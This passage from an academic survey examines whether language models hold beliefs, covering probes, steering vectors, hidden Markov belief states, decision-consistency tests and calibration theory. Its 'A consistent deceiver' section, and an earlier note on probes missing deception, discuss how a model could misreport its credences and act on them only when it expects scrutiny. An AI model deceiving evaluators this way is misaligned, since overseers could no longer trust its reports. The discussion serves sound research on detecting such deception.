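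Yang and Jia also fine-tuned Llama to retract its mistakes, which raised the share of wrong answers it retracted on these questions from 26% to 85%. After fine-tuning, the original vector still controlled retraction, and the original probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than before.

### Truth, or the model's own answer

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Yu, Li and colleagues offer an explanation of such results that doesn't involve truth. A model can reach the same answer through many different texts, which they call the answer's basin. The basin's mass is the total probability of those texts, so the model is most likely to give the answer with the greatest mass. They hypothesize that probes and steering vectors meant for correctness actually follow this mass, and appear to follow correctness because capable models usually give the right answer.

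To separate the two, Yu and colleagues trained probes on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In one condition, the model assigned a much higher probability to the right answer. In the other, it assigned a higher probability to the wrong one. Both conditions used correct labels and the instruction to prefer the right answer. On new questions, the probes from the first condition chose the right answer more often than a simple baseline, which picks the answer whose tokens have the highest average log-probability. The probes from the second condition did worse than the baseline. This happened in all twelve combinations of four models and three sets of questions.

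They also trained probes using only wrong answers, teaching them to prefer whichever one the model assigned a higher probability. On a set of science questions, these probes still picked the right answer 70 to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 65% for the baseline.

Yu and colleagues tested steering in Gemma-3-4B by building a vector from the difference between right and wrong answers and adding it to the model's activations. The vector pushed the model towards whichever answer it already preferred, right or wrong. A vector that represented truth should have pushed it towards the right answer in both cases, so this one seems to have strengthened the model's existing preference instead.

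These results are discouraging for anyone who wants a truth detector, but their implications for belief are less clear. A probe for belief should detect what the model believes even when the belief is false. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence as its probability of assenting to a claim, and on that definition a successful probe should find something close to answer mass. Yu and colleagues also found that activations before an answer partly predict how concentrated the model's probability will be on a single answer, so these activations carry some information about confidence.

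The hypothesis is a bigger problem if we want to know when a model says something it doesn't believe. Suppose the Harnby model has a low credence that the charter is early, but training has made it likely to say that it is. A probe that follows answer mass would favour the early date, and the researcher would miss the deception. The researcher also couldn't use the probe to confirm a credence estimated from the model's token probabilities, since both would depend on how likely the model was to give the answer.

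This explanation has not been shown to apply to every probe. Most of these experiments used fixed lists of answers, and the models were either only pretrained or small by current standards. Yang and Jia report that a model's uncertainty predicted retraction much less well than their probes did, which suggests that the probes detected something besides uncertainty. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* proposes another explanation, in which steering changes the probabilities the model assigns to underlying concepts before taking the prompt into account. A convincing test for belief would use claims on which the truth, the model's likely answer and its other behaviour all differ.

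### "Belief states" in hidden Markov models

Some researchers use "belief" in a narrower mathematical sense. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between states an observer cannot see, and produces symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. Suppose a machine prints the letter F 80% of the time in state A and 30% of the time in state B. An observer who starts out thinking the two states equally likely and then sees an F should have a credence of 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73, that the machine was in state A. The belief state is the set of probabilities the observer assigns to the hidden states, given all the symbols so far.

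In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. The models received no explanation, but they learned to predict the letters well. Linear probes could recover the belief state from the models' activations. The best probe for each combination of model and process explained between 83 and 99% of the variation in the correct probabilities, while probes trained on shuffled belief states explained almost none.

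For most of the processes, the belief state contains more information than the probabilities of the next letter, and the activations contained this extra information. Balcells and colleagues also replaced the relevant part of the activations. The predictions stayed about as good when the replacement matched the correct belief state, and became much worse when it encoded an unrelated one.

The researchers could calculate the credences that an ideal observer would have and compare the activations with those numbers, instead of with labels for true and false. Nobody can do this for the claim about Harnby. The results show that a language model can represent graded probabilities and use them to predict. But they concern the state of a letter-printing process within one long prompt, and a model could track that state without having any credence about when a town received its charter.

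## Action-guidance as a criterion of belief

According to the action-guidance criterion, a credence reading is a system's credence only if the system's choices depend on it in the right way.

The words "in the right way" are there because a credence can affect behaviour without guiding it. Someone convinced that a lift is about to fall may shake so much that she presses the wrong button. Her credence caused the mistake, but she did not act on that credence. A credence guides a choice by making some options look better than others, given what the agent wants.

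Researchers don't know what, if anything, language models want. To deal with this problem, Khurram Yamin and five colleagues (2026) allow the model almost any aims, while Smolin and Wilder (2026) state the aims in the prompt.

### Testing reports without knowing the aims

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin's group describe a patient to a model and ask for the probability that the patient has a certain condition. In a separate conversation, so that the reported probability can't influence the diagnosis, they give the same description and ask the model for a diagnosis. Let x be the description, p the reported probability and a the model's action, which here is the diagnosis. Let θ be 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. Only the researchers know θ.

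They then ask whether any roughly rational agent with p as its credence could have acted as the model did. Such an agent doesn't have to choose the best action every time. It takes each action a with some probability qₐ, and it sets these probabilities to maximize

Σₐ qₐ·U(a) − C(q), where U(a) = p·u(a, 1) + (1 − p)·u(a, 0).

U(a) is the expected utility of action a. C is a penalty, of unspecified form, that can make the agent spread its choices over several actions. With one common form, an agent choosing between two actions takes the better one 73% of the time when it is worth one unit more. With another, the agent weighs expected utility against departing from a default policy, which resembles how developers often fine-tune language models.

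The researchers prove that the reports and actions of any such agent meet two conditions. One is sufficiency: the report must contain all the information about the outcome that the action reveals. In symbols,

Pr(θ = 1 | p, a) = Pr(θ = 1 | p).

Suppose a model reports a 0.4 probability of illness for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses the illness in 50 of them and clears the other 50. If 30 of the first group and 10 of the second are ill, then 40 of the 100 are ill and the reported probability is right on average. But the rate of illness is 60% among the patients the model diagnosed and 20% among those it cleared, so its choice of whom to diagnose uses information that is missing from the reported probability.

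The other condition, monotonicity, is that as p rises, choices must shift toward actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Let dₐ = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), the advantage of taking action a when the patient is ill rather than well. The sum Σₐ qₐ·dₐ must never fall as p rises. With two actions, this means the model must not become less likely to diagnose an illness as its reported probability of that illness rises. With more actions, the researchers don't know the values of dₐ, so they use a computer to search for values that would make the sum rise. If none exist, no utilities can reconcile the reports with the choices.

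The utility function u may depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the description x. Without this restriction, we could say that the agent attaches utility 1 to whatever it does for each patient and 0 to everything else. Any behaviour would then maximize utility, even that of an agent with no beliefs about illness. The restriction also means that a model that diagnosed heart disease in every patient over 70 out of habit would look the same as one that believed older patients were more likely to have it. The researchers choose to count such a habit as part of the model's beliefs.

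They also prove a converse. If the reports and actions meet both conditions, some agent of this kind, or of a slightly wider kind, could hold the reported probabilities as its credences and produce the same pattern of reports, outcomes and actions. So no further test of that data could show that the reports are false without stronger assumptions about the model's aims. But the result does not show that the model is such an agent. The researchers compare passing the tests to surviving an attempt at falsification.

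### Four medical tasks

The tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants, with 200 cases each and five repetitions. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout, which made 16 combinations of task and model.

Sufficiency failed in all 16 cases. To measure by how much, the researchers trained a separate program to predict the true diagnosis, first from the model's report alone and then from the report and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error, averaged over the four tasks.

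| Model | Reduction in error from adding the action | Tasks with clear monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

For DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at minimal effort, the average reduction was compatible with zero. The choices did better on monotonicity. In nine combinations, they shifted clearly in the right direction with every change between neighbouring levels of reported risk. In six more, the data fitted a weaker version of monotonicity, which allows reported risk to change with no net shift in choices. Only Llama-4 Scout on the fever task violated even the weaker version.

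The failures of sufficiency suggest that the models "know more than they say", but rounding or differences in utilities could also explain them. A model with credences of 0.34 and 0.26 in two patients' illnesses might report 0.3 for both and diagnose only the first. Its diagnoses would then add information simply because it had rounded its reports. The restriction on utilities also matters. A doctor may reasonably worry more about missing heart disease in one patient than in another, and the prompts didn't specify how bad each kind of error was. If the weight a model gave to errors varied with the patient's age, and age also predicted illness, its actions would add information about illness even if every report was sincere.

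The tests are also too weak in one respect. Suppose a model squared all its credences before reporting them, so that 0.9 became 0.81 and 0.5 became 0.25. The reports would keep the same order, and anyone who knew a report could work out the original credence, so the model would meet both conditions as well as before. The tests can show that a report contains the information that guides the model's choices, but they can't distinguish a credence of 0.75 in the claim about Harnby from one of 0.56. To determine the scale, researchers have to know something about the stakes.

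### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder assume that each case gives rise to one hidden number z between 0 and 1, and that all the model's answers about that case are noisy signs of z. They don't treat any single answer as the model's belief. If the model has no settled degree of belief about a case, no value of z should predict its answers well.

The study used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model decided whether patients should be tested for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

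Each case came with 16 questions. One asked for a probability, and two asked the model to choose a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for decisions, and 12 of those questions specified a probability threshold, the payoffs of a bet or how much worse one kind of error would be than another.

For a yes-or-no decision j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ·logit(z), with βⱼ > 0.

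Here logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)), which is 0 when z is one half and increases with z. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, and a larger βⱼ makes the switch sharper. With αⱼ = 2.77 and βⱼ = 4, for example, the switch is at z = 1/3. The model says yes 94% of the time when z is 0.5 and 6% of the time when z is 0.2. Because βⱼ must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes yes more likely.

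The stated probability fixes the scale. Smolin and Wilder assume that it varies around z according to a Beta distribution,

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ),

whose average is z and whose spread shrinks as φ grows. Otherwise z could be any quantity that put the cases in the right order.

After fitting the equations to some of the cases, they inferred z for new cases from the model's three probability answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse. Their main measure was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones.

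Allowing two hidden numbers for each case, or more flexible curves, made almost no difference to the predictions, which gives little reason to think that more than one number is needed. For the best language models, the equations also predicted decisions in a wording or domain they had not been fitted to, which a rule that works only for kidney patients could not do.

The hidden number, z, also helps with rounded and noisy reports. Smolin and Wilder repeated the sufficiency test with z, estimated from all 16 answers, in place of a single report, and the violations for highly capable models averaged less than 5% in relative terms. Much of what a report leaves out may therefore come from imprecise measurement. In the best models, a single stated probability is almost as predictive as z. This is good evidence that verbalized probabilities are close to what guides these models' decisions, at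 least when the model reasons before answering, as it did here.

### Three ways to set one threshold

Ranking cases correctly is not enough, because a vague impression of how ill a patient looks could do that. The decisions with stated stakes are a stricter test. Consider three instructions about a patient who may have kidney disease:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
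- Accept a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.
- Decide whether to screen, when missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient.

The bet is worth accepting at any credence above one third, as in the earlier calculation. At credence p, the expected loss is 2p without screening and 1 − p with it, so screening is also better when p is above one third. An agent that cares only about the stated points and losses should therefore switch at the same credence in all three cases. At a credence of 0.40, the bet gains 0.20 points on average, and the expected loss is 0.60 with screening and 0.80 without it. At 0.25, the bet loses 0.25 points on average, and the expected loss is 0.75 with screening and 0.50 without it.

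Smolin and Wilder estimated the degree of belief at which three representative models switched decisions. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed closest to the instructed thresholds, while Qwen3 32B and especially Gemma 3 4B departed further from them. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another form.

This doesn't show that the weaker models had no degrees of belief. Their choices in each wording still followed a common underlying number, but the models did not convert it into decisions on a consistent scale. Smolin and Wilder add that reluctance to bet could be risk aversion. Someone who dislikes gambling may refuse a bet on rain at odds she considers favourable and still take an umbrella because of the same forecast.

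Comparing the wordings can also help to separate credences from utilities. The Harnby model's bets fitted a credence of 0.50, or one of 0.75 if it gave losing a point three times as much weight as gaining one. The wording with an explicit threshold doesn't involve points. If the model accepted the claim for every threshold up to 75% and rejected it for higher ones, a credence of 0.75 and the extra weight on losses would explain both results. This assumes that the model applies the threshold it is given, since the general problem of state-dependent utility remains for any agent whose aims we don't know.

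### Models that ignore their own confidence

Other studies have found a much looser connection between what models say and what they do. Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' bets went in the same direction as their stated beliefs. According to the summary of this result in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), well-calibrated reports of uncertainty did not necessarily lead to consistent actions.

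In the sharpest example, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*) gave models exam questions and let them answer or abstain. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining earned nothing. A model with confidence c in its answer should answer only if its expected score, c − (1 − c)λ, is at least 0, which means c must be at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ is 1, about 91% when λ is 10 and about 99% when λ is 100.

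The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Wang and colleagues compared ten models' decisions with the ones their stated confidence implied. For penalties of 10 or more, the decisions agreed between 12 and 62% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 51%, far from the threshold for answering, but its decisions agreed with its confidence 19% of the time. All ten models would have scored better if a simple program had used their stated confidence to decide whether to answer. Telling the models to decide this way themselves had almost no effect.

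Small models also fail at simpler decisions. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), six Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models estimated probabilities such as a student's risk of dropping out and then decided what to do. If unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, support is worthwhile at any risk above 9.1%. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probabilities they stated in the same reply.

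The stated probabilities also changed when payoffs appeared, typically by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain. This is a different sort of failure, because the evidence about the student was the same. The harm a mistake would do is a reason to act more cautiously, but not a reason to think the student is more likely to drop out. A number that changes with the stakes is therefore a poor candidate for a credence, even if it fits the choice.

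In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether models can identify what drives their choices. They asked four families of models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They estimated each attribute's weight from earlier choices, and these weights predicted 80.4% of new choices. The models also named the attribute that had mattered most, but they picked the one with the greatest estimated influence only 61.0% of the time.

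In some of these mismatches, the two attributes were nearly tied. In a follow-up, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the named attribute differed from the estimated one and removed one or the other from the prompt. Removing the estimated attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. The models' choices were systematic, but the reasons they gave were often wrong, which is a good reason to distrust a model's reports of its motives. The finding matters less for credences, because the weight an agent puts on a drug's safety is closer to a preference than to a degree of belief.

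### Newer models or different tasks

Some of the disagreement between these studies depends on whether the models reasoned before answering. Smolin and Wilder's prompts all asked for reasoning first. In the study of small models, reasoning cut the share of contradictory decisions to 5–8% for the three most coherent models, though smaller models improved less.

Sun and colleagues found the same effect in newer models. They showed each model a table of past cases from which it could work out the exact probability of an outcome, and asked separately for that probability and for decisions at nine thresholds. In the simplest versions, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning effort made no consequential errors. Neither did Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high effort. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often chose badly. Even when given the probability in the prompt, it took the implied action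 only 87 to 90% of the time, which suggests that it had trouble calculating which action to take, whatever it believed the probability to be.

But neither reasoning nor model age explains Wang and colleagues' results. A reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest agreement of their ten models, at 12%. Gemini 3 Flash, which made no costly errors in Sun and colleagues' simplest tasks, agreed with its stated confidence only 40% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam.

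The kind of decision seems to matter more. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the model recommended an action about a patient, a player or an experiment. In Wang and colleagues' study, it had to decide whether to withhold its own answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model has a deep-seated tendency to answer, which the penalties in the prompt didn't overcome. A student who can't bear to leave an exam question blank may also guess against her own interests, even though her confidence guides what she revises and when she asks for help. The result shows only that stated confidence doesn't guide the decision to answer, so it may still guide other decisions.

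Wang and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model's actual confidence fits its decisions better than the stated figure does. But for its decisions to fit its confidence at a penalty of 100, a model would have to be at least 99% sure of nearly every answer, including answers to questions that it mostly got wrong. A tendency to answer is the simpler explanation.

Whether a model's stated probabilities guide its actions therefore depends on the kind of action. For the strongest models, they guide recommendations when the stakes are clearly stated, but the best evidence on abstaining suggests that stated probabilities don't guide it. That evidence dates from January 2026, before the strongest current models, so the gap may have narrowed since.

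### Does following instructions count?

A critic might object that a model that accepts a bet at the right odds has no interest in the points and is only doing what the prompt asks. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, a 2025 study in which models staked an invented currency called LLMCoin, concedes that it did little to convince them that the currency mattered.

The objection would succeed against an attempt to discover what a model wants, but where the model's aim comes from matters less for discovering what it believes. An employee who does not personally care whether customers get wet may still follow a rule to put out umbrellas when rain is more likely than not. Whether she puts them out depends on her credence in rain, so her behaviour is evidence of it. An instruction can even improve the evidence, because the researcher then knows which aim to assume.

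That advantage disappears if the model follows the instruction only loosely, and many do. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same models and four medical tasks as the tests of sufficiency and monotonicity. They estimated how much weight each model's choices gave to avoiding a missed illness, a wrong diagnosis or a deferral. When a prompt specified these weights, the models' choices usually moved toward them, but some stopped short, some overshot and some moved in the wrong direction. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models instructed to play a character adopted the character's broad priorities more reliably than the exact balance between them.

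These results are evidence against the idea that models have no tendencies except obedience, but they also make credences harder to infer. If a researcher assumes that the model has adopted the stated costs and it hasn't, the inferred credence will be wrong. Asking the model which costs it is using isn't a reliable way to correct the error. When Yamin and colleagues did this, the models' answers explained between 24 and 60% of their decisions, depending on the model and the form of the question, while the costs estimated from behaviour explained 61 to 82%.

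A more serious version of the objection is that reports and choices may agree without either depending on a credence. Both could respond directly to the same features of the prompt, such as the patient's age and blood pressure. Sun and colleagues showed that something like this can happen by training Qwen3-8B, a small model, with rewards only for its decisions. The decisions improved considerably, but its reported probabilities became only slightly more accurate. The researchers suggest that the model had learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action.

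To rule out a shortcut, researchers would have to change the credence and nothing else. Supplying a probability in the prompt comes close. When Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, its own earlier estimate, the share of its decisions that fitted a single loss function rose from 74.6% to 100%. But the models also began to act as though deferring carried a greater loss, so the extra sentence had changed their apparent aims as well as their information.

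Yang and Jia changed models' activations directly to make them retract their answers, a method that avoids adding words to the prompt. If changing one internal state shifted a model's stated probability and its switching points in all three of Smolin and Wilder's wordings by matching amounts, a shortcut would be a much less plausible explanation.

### A consistent deceiver

A model could also pass these tests by lying. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* acknowledges that its tests would not detect deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent. Even a model that simply halved every probability before reporting it would meet both conditions without changing any action, for the same reason as the model that squared its credences.

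Stating the stakes makes it harder for a model to misreport its credence undetected. Suppose a model has credence 0.60 that a patient has kidney disease but reports 0.30, and screening is worthwhile only if the probability is above one third. The report implies that the model should not recommend screening, so if it does, the researcher can see the discrepancy. To avoid detection, the model has to act on the false number every time, even when its real credence implies that a different choice would have a better expected outcome.

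Someone who pretends to think rain unlikely, and always leaves her umbrella at home to keep up the pretence, will get wet. Such consequences deter people from acting on beliefs they don't hold. A model that forgoes imaginary points in a test may lose nothing it cares about, so it can easily keep up the pretence.

An interpretationist might reply that an agent that acted on 0.30 in every possible situation would have that credence and would not be hiding another. That seems right, but a deceiver acts on 0.30 only while it expects someone to compare its choices with its reports, and on 0.60 when it has something to gain. On Lewis's view, an agent's beliefs depend partly on what it would do in situations that never arise. Researchers therefore need to include decisions that the model has no reason to connect with its earlier reports, preferably including some whose results matter to whatever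 the model is trying to achieve.

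## Calibration and accuracy as criteria of belief

Researchers can compare a model's credence readings with the facts without knowing the model's preferences. They usually test for calibration. The readings are calibrated if about 70% of the claims with a reading of 0.7 are true, and likewise for every other value.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while knowing very little. Suppose there are 100 claims in two groups of 50, with 45 true claims in the first and 5 in the second. Half the claims are true, so a forecaster who answers 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who answers 0.9 for the first group and 0.1 for the second is also perfectly calibrated, and is much more informative.

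The Brier score, here an average over the claims, is lower and therefore better for the second forecaster. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three terms:

Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

The forecaster gives forecast fₖ to nₖ of the N claims; oₖ is the share of those claims that are true, and o is the share of all N claims that are true. The first sum, reliability, measures miscalibration despite its name, and is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The second sum, resolution, measures how well the forecasts sort the claims into groups that are mostly true and groups that are mostly false. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the claims.

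| Answers | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to everything | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The system in the last row sorts the claims well but is too cautious. Suppose it also bets at 0.7 and 0.3, so it will pay 0.70 for a ticket on a claim in the first group but not 0.80. A researcher who changes its answers to 0.9 and 0.1 improves the score from 0.13 to 0.09, but the system still refuses to pay 0.80. At a credence of 0.7, it would expect the change to worsen its score, from 0.21 for answering 0.7 to 0.25 for answering 0.9. Recalibration has improved the forecast, but the system still acts on the old numbers.

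### A frequency argument for the axioms

Bas van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, gives calibration a more basic role, as what vindicates a probability judgement. He compares such a judgement to a decision to see a play, which is reasonable if the reviews were good and vindicated if the performance is good. Ramsey and de Finetti count a judgement as vindicated if bets based on it don't lose, whereas van Fraassen counts it as vindicated if it is calibrated. On both views, a set of judgements is unreasonable if nothing that could happen would vindicate it. Van Fraassen proves that a set of credences could be calibrated exactly when it obeys the probability axioms.

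Suppose the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain has the same two credences about many other days. She comes closest to calibration if it rains on 55% of those days, which matches the nearest coherent pair of credences (0.55 and 0.45), but each of her credences is still off by 0.05. An agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated if it rained on 60% of the days.

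The agent must have all the same credences on each of the imagined days. Ordinary calibration tests don't require this, so incoherent forecasts can pass them. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 to each claim in one group, 0.1 to each claim in another group of the same size, and 0.5 to the negation of every claim. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second are true, then half the negations are true and all the answers are calibrated. But the credences for a claim and its negation add up to 1.4 in the first group and 0.6 in the second, rather than 1.

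Van Fraassen's theorem supports the axioms but doesn't narrow down an agent's credences any further. All 24 arrangements of the rain and train credences are coherent, so each matches some possible set of frequencies. To choose among them by this standard, we need the actual frequencies.

The principle of charity gives a reason to expect credences to fit the actual frequencies. Someone who regularly catches her trains probably has mostly true beliefs about the timetable. If a model's readings are high for truths and low for falsehoods over thousands of claims, the simplest explanation is that the readings reflect what the model has learned about the world. This explanation is much weaker if researchers produced the match by training a probe on correct labels or by adjusting the numbers afterwards.

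### Which claims to count

Whether a reading is calibrated depends on the claims in the test. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a reading can be calibrated over a whole set of questions but badly wrong on parts of it. For example, answering 0.5 for each of the 100 claims above is right on average but off by 0.4 in each group.

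Their own example is less fair because it includes only questions that a model answered wrongly, where any confidence above zero is too high. Even an ideal forecaster would fail that test. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), allows a critic to select cases in almost any way, as long as the selection doesn't depend on how they turn out.

A single claim can still belong to many groups. Suppose that 92% of the historical claims to which the Harnby model gives a token probability of 0.92 are true, but only 60% of those about small-town charters are. The reading for Harnby is then calibrated for the larger group and much too high for the smaller one.

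Van Fraassen gives a case in which changing the reference class leads to incoherence. Someone in Toronto consults an almanac and puts the chance of any precipitation today at 1/5. Then they see a cold, overcast December sky and put the chance of snow at 1/3. Snow is a kind of precipitation, so it can't be more probable than precipitation. Van Fraassen thinks rationality leaves the choice of class to the forecaster, within limits such as the probability axioms, which rule out combining 1/5 with 1/3. That is a sensible view of rationality, but it means we would have to know how a model classifies a claim before we could infer its credence from frequencies.

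### What a coherent forecaster must expect

Dawid's main result is that a coherent forecaster who predicts the next day's weather every day, and then learns what happened, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Whatever the earlier errors were, the forecaster expects each day's difference between outcome and forecast to be zero on average, and so expects the errors to cancel out, like gains and losses in a long series of fair bets.

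Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that they think the next day is equally likely to exceed or not, and for years 80% of days have been warmer. The forecaster had already seen the whole record when choosing today's figure, so if it really is their even-odds temperature, the record gives them no reason to raise it, even though raising it seems like common sense. Dawid concluded that recalibrating such forecasts is incoherent. Since no realistic forecaster would rule out being miscalibrated, he came to doubt that the theory of coherence applies everywhere. He left open whether some coherent set of credences could correct itself by taking its own record into account, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can.

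The statistician Joseph Kadane replied, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, that a complete set of prior credences already specifies how to respond to every possible record, though he admitted that nobody could write one out. Real forecasters only approximate such a prior, which seems reason enough for them to learn from their mistakes.

Every coherent forecaster who gets feedback is almost sure of being calibrated in the long run. In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), Teddy Seidenfeld drew the consequence that matters more for the question of belief, which is that this expectation can't favour one coherent opinion over another. In Kadane's example, someone is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent and fully expects to be calibrated, but will probably turn out to be wrong within days.

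*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) showed that a coherent agent who gets no feedback may not even expect to be calibrated. Suppose a reader takes 100 claims from one old book. She is 70% sure that the book is an honest history, in which case the claims are all true. Otherwise it is a hoax and they are all false. Her credence in each claim is 0.7, but she knows that either all or none of them are true, so she is certain to be miscalibrated on this set even though nothing is wrong with her credences. A language model that answers each question in a new chat also gets no feedback, and many of its answers may depend on the same sources.

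Seidenfeld also complains that scoring people on calibration over a short run rewards them for hiding their opinions. The cautious system above could be perfectly calibrated by answering 0.5 to everything, if it knew that half the claims were true. A forecaster with feedback can also repair a bad record. If only six of the ten claims it rated at 80% were true, it can give 80% to ten more claims that it is certain of, and 16 of the 20 will then be true. The Brier score doesn't reward either trick, because it is a proper scoring rule.

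People also sincerely hold miscalibrated credences. Suppose a football fan gives her team a 90% chance of winning every week and bets accordingly, although it wins half its matches. Her credence is 0.9, since that figure predicts what she will say and how much she will stake, even though 0.5 would predict the results better. If we attributed a credence of 0.5 to her, we could no longer explain why she keeps losing money.

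### Calibration after fine-tuning

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that the larger models of the time were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The GPT-4 Technical Report, published in 2023, found that fine-tuning had made the model's calibration worse. For a while, these results suggested a simple account in which pretraining produces calibrated probabilities and training on human ratings then makes them less calibrated.

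Newer evidence fits that account less well. Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version that Nvidia had fine-tuned further on human preferences. They asked each model the same question 16 times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. Fine-tuning slightly improved what Murphy calls reliability, reducing the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.365 to 0.325. But the original model's confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 59% of the time, while the fine-tuned model's did so 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

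This comparison covers one pair of models and 200 questions per task, so it can't establish what fine-tuning does in general. But it shows that a calibration figure alone can hide the more important change.

### Calibration without coherence

In their main study, Matta and colleagues used CoherenceBench, a set of tests for coherence, calibration and sensitivity to wording. They gave Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking 1,500 factual questions and measured its confidence in three ways.

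| Source of the confidence | Typical gap between confidence and accuracy | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.778 | 56% |
| Probability of the token "true" | 0.700 | 60% |
| Share of 16 answers that agree | 0.251 | 82.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, widely used measures appear well calibrated but violate coherence. In this test, however, the first two measures were very badly calibrated, because nearly all their values were close to 0 or 1. They were also incoherent. When the model gave several incompatible answers to a question, it tended to rate each as almost certain, and the sum of its stated probabilities differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

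The third measure seemed to violate a different rule on 31% of questions. The test used two-step questions, such as who is married to the director of a certain film. Matta and colleagues then supplied the director's name and asked only the second part. They counted a violation if confidence fell, reasoning that the second question is easier. But a model might be confident of the wrong director and know who that person's spouse is. Given the right name, it could coherently be less sure of the answer. Some of the 31% may therefore be ordinary mistakes about the first step.

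Calibration and coherence often go together in practice, though neither logically guarantees the other, and Matta and colleagues suggest that they are unrelated. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct reasoned step by step, its calibration error fell by 22% and its violations of the multiplication rule for two-step questions fell by 41%. Potash found that persistent incoherence in seven frontier models was a sign of factual error. A model that makes fewer mistakes will tend to do better on both measures, so this relationship gives no extra reason to think that either measure identifies the model's credences.

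### Confidence that predicts choices better than truth

Kumaran directly tested whether a model's stated confidence is an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". The test covered eight models, four of which reasoned before answering.

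Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, it put pairs of answers in the right order 16 percentage points more often when predicting the decision than when predicting correctness. Token probabilities showed no such gap on average. In the four models that didn't reason, Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision 64% of the time in the median case, but correctness only 49% of the time.

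The same difference appeared inside Gemma 4 31B. Kumaran trained probes on the model's activations immediately after it gave an answer, before any mention of withholding it. The probes ranked answers by whether the model later withheld them with 94% success, and by whether they were correct with 66% success. Steering the model along a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often it withheld answers.

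These results complicate the earlier evidence that stated confidence doesn't guide abstaining. The models in that study almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, whereas Kumaran's models faced no penalties and withheld between 4% and 83% of their answers. Stated confidence may therefore influence which answers a model withholds, even if the model doesn't change how many it withholds when the penalty changes.

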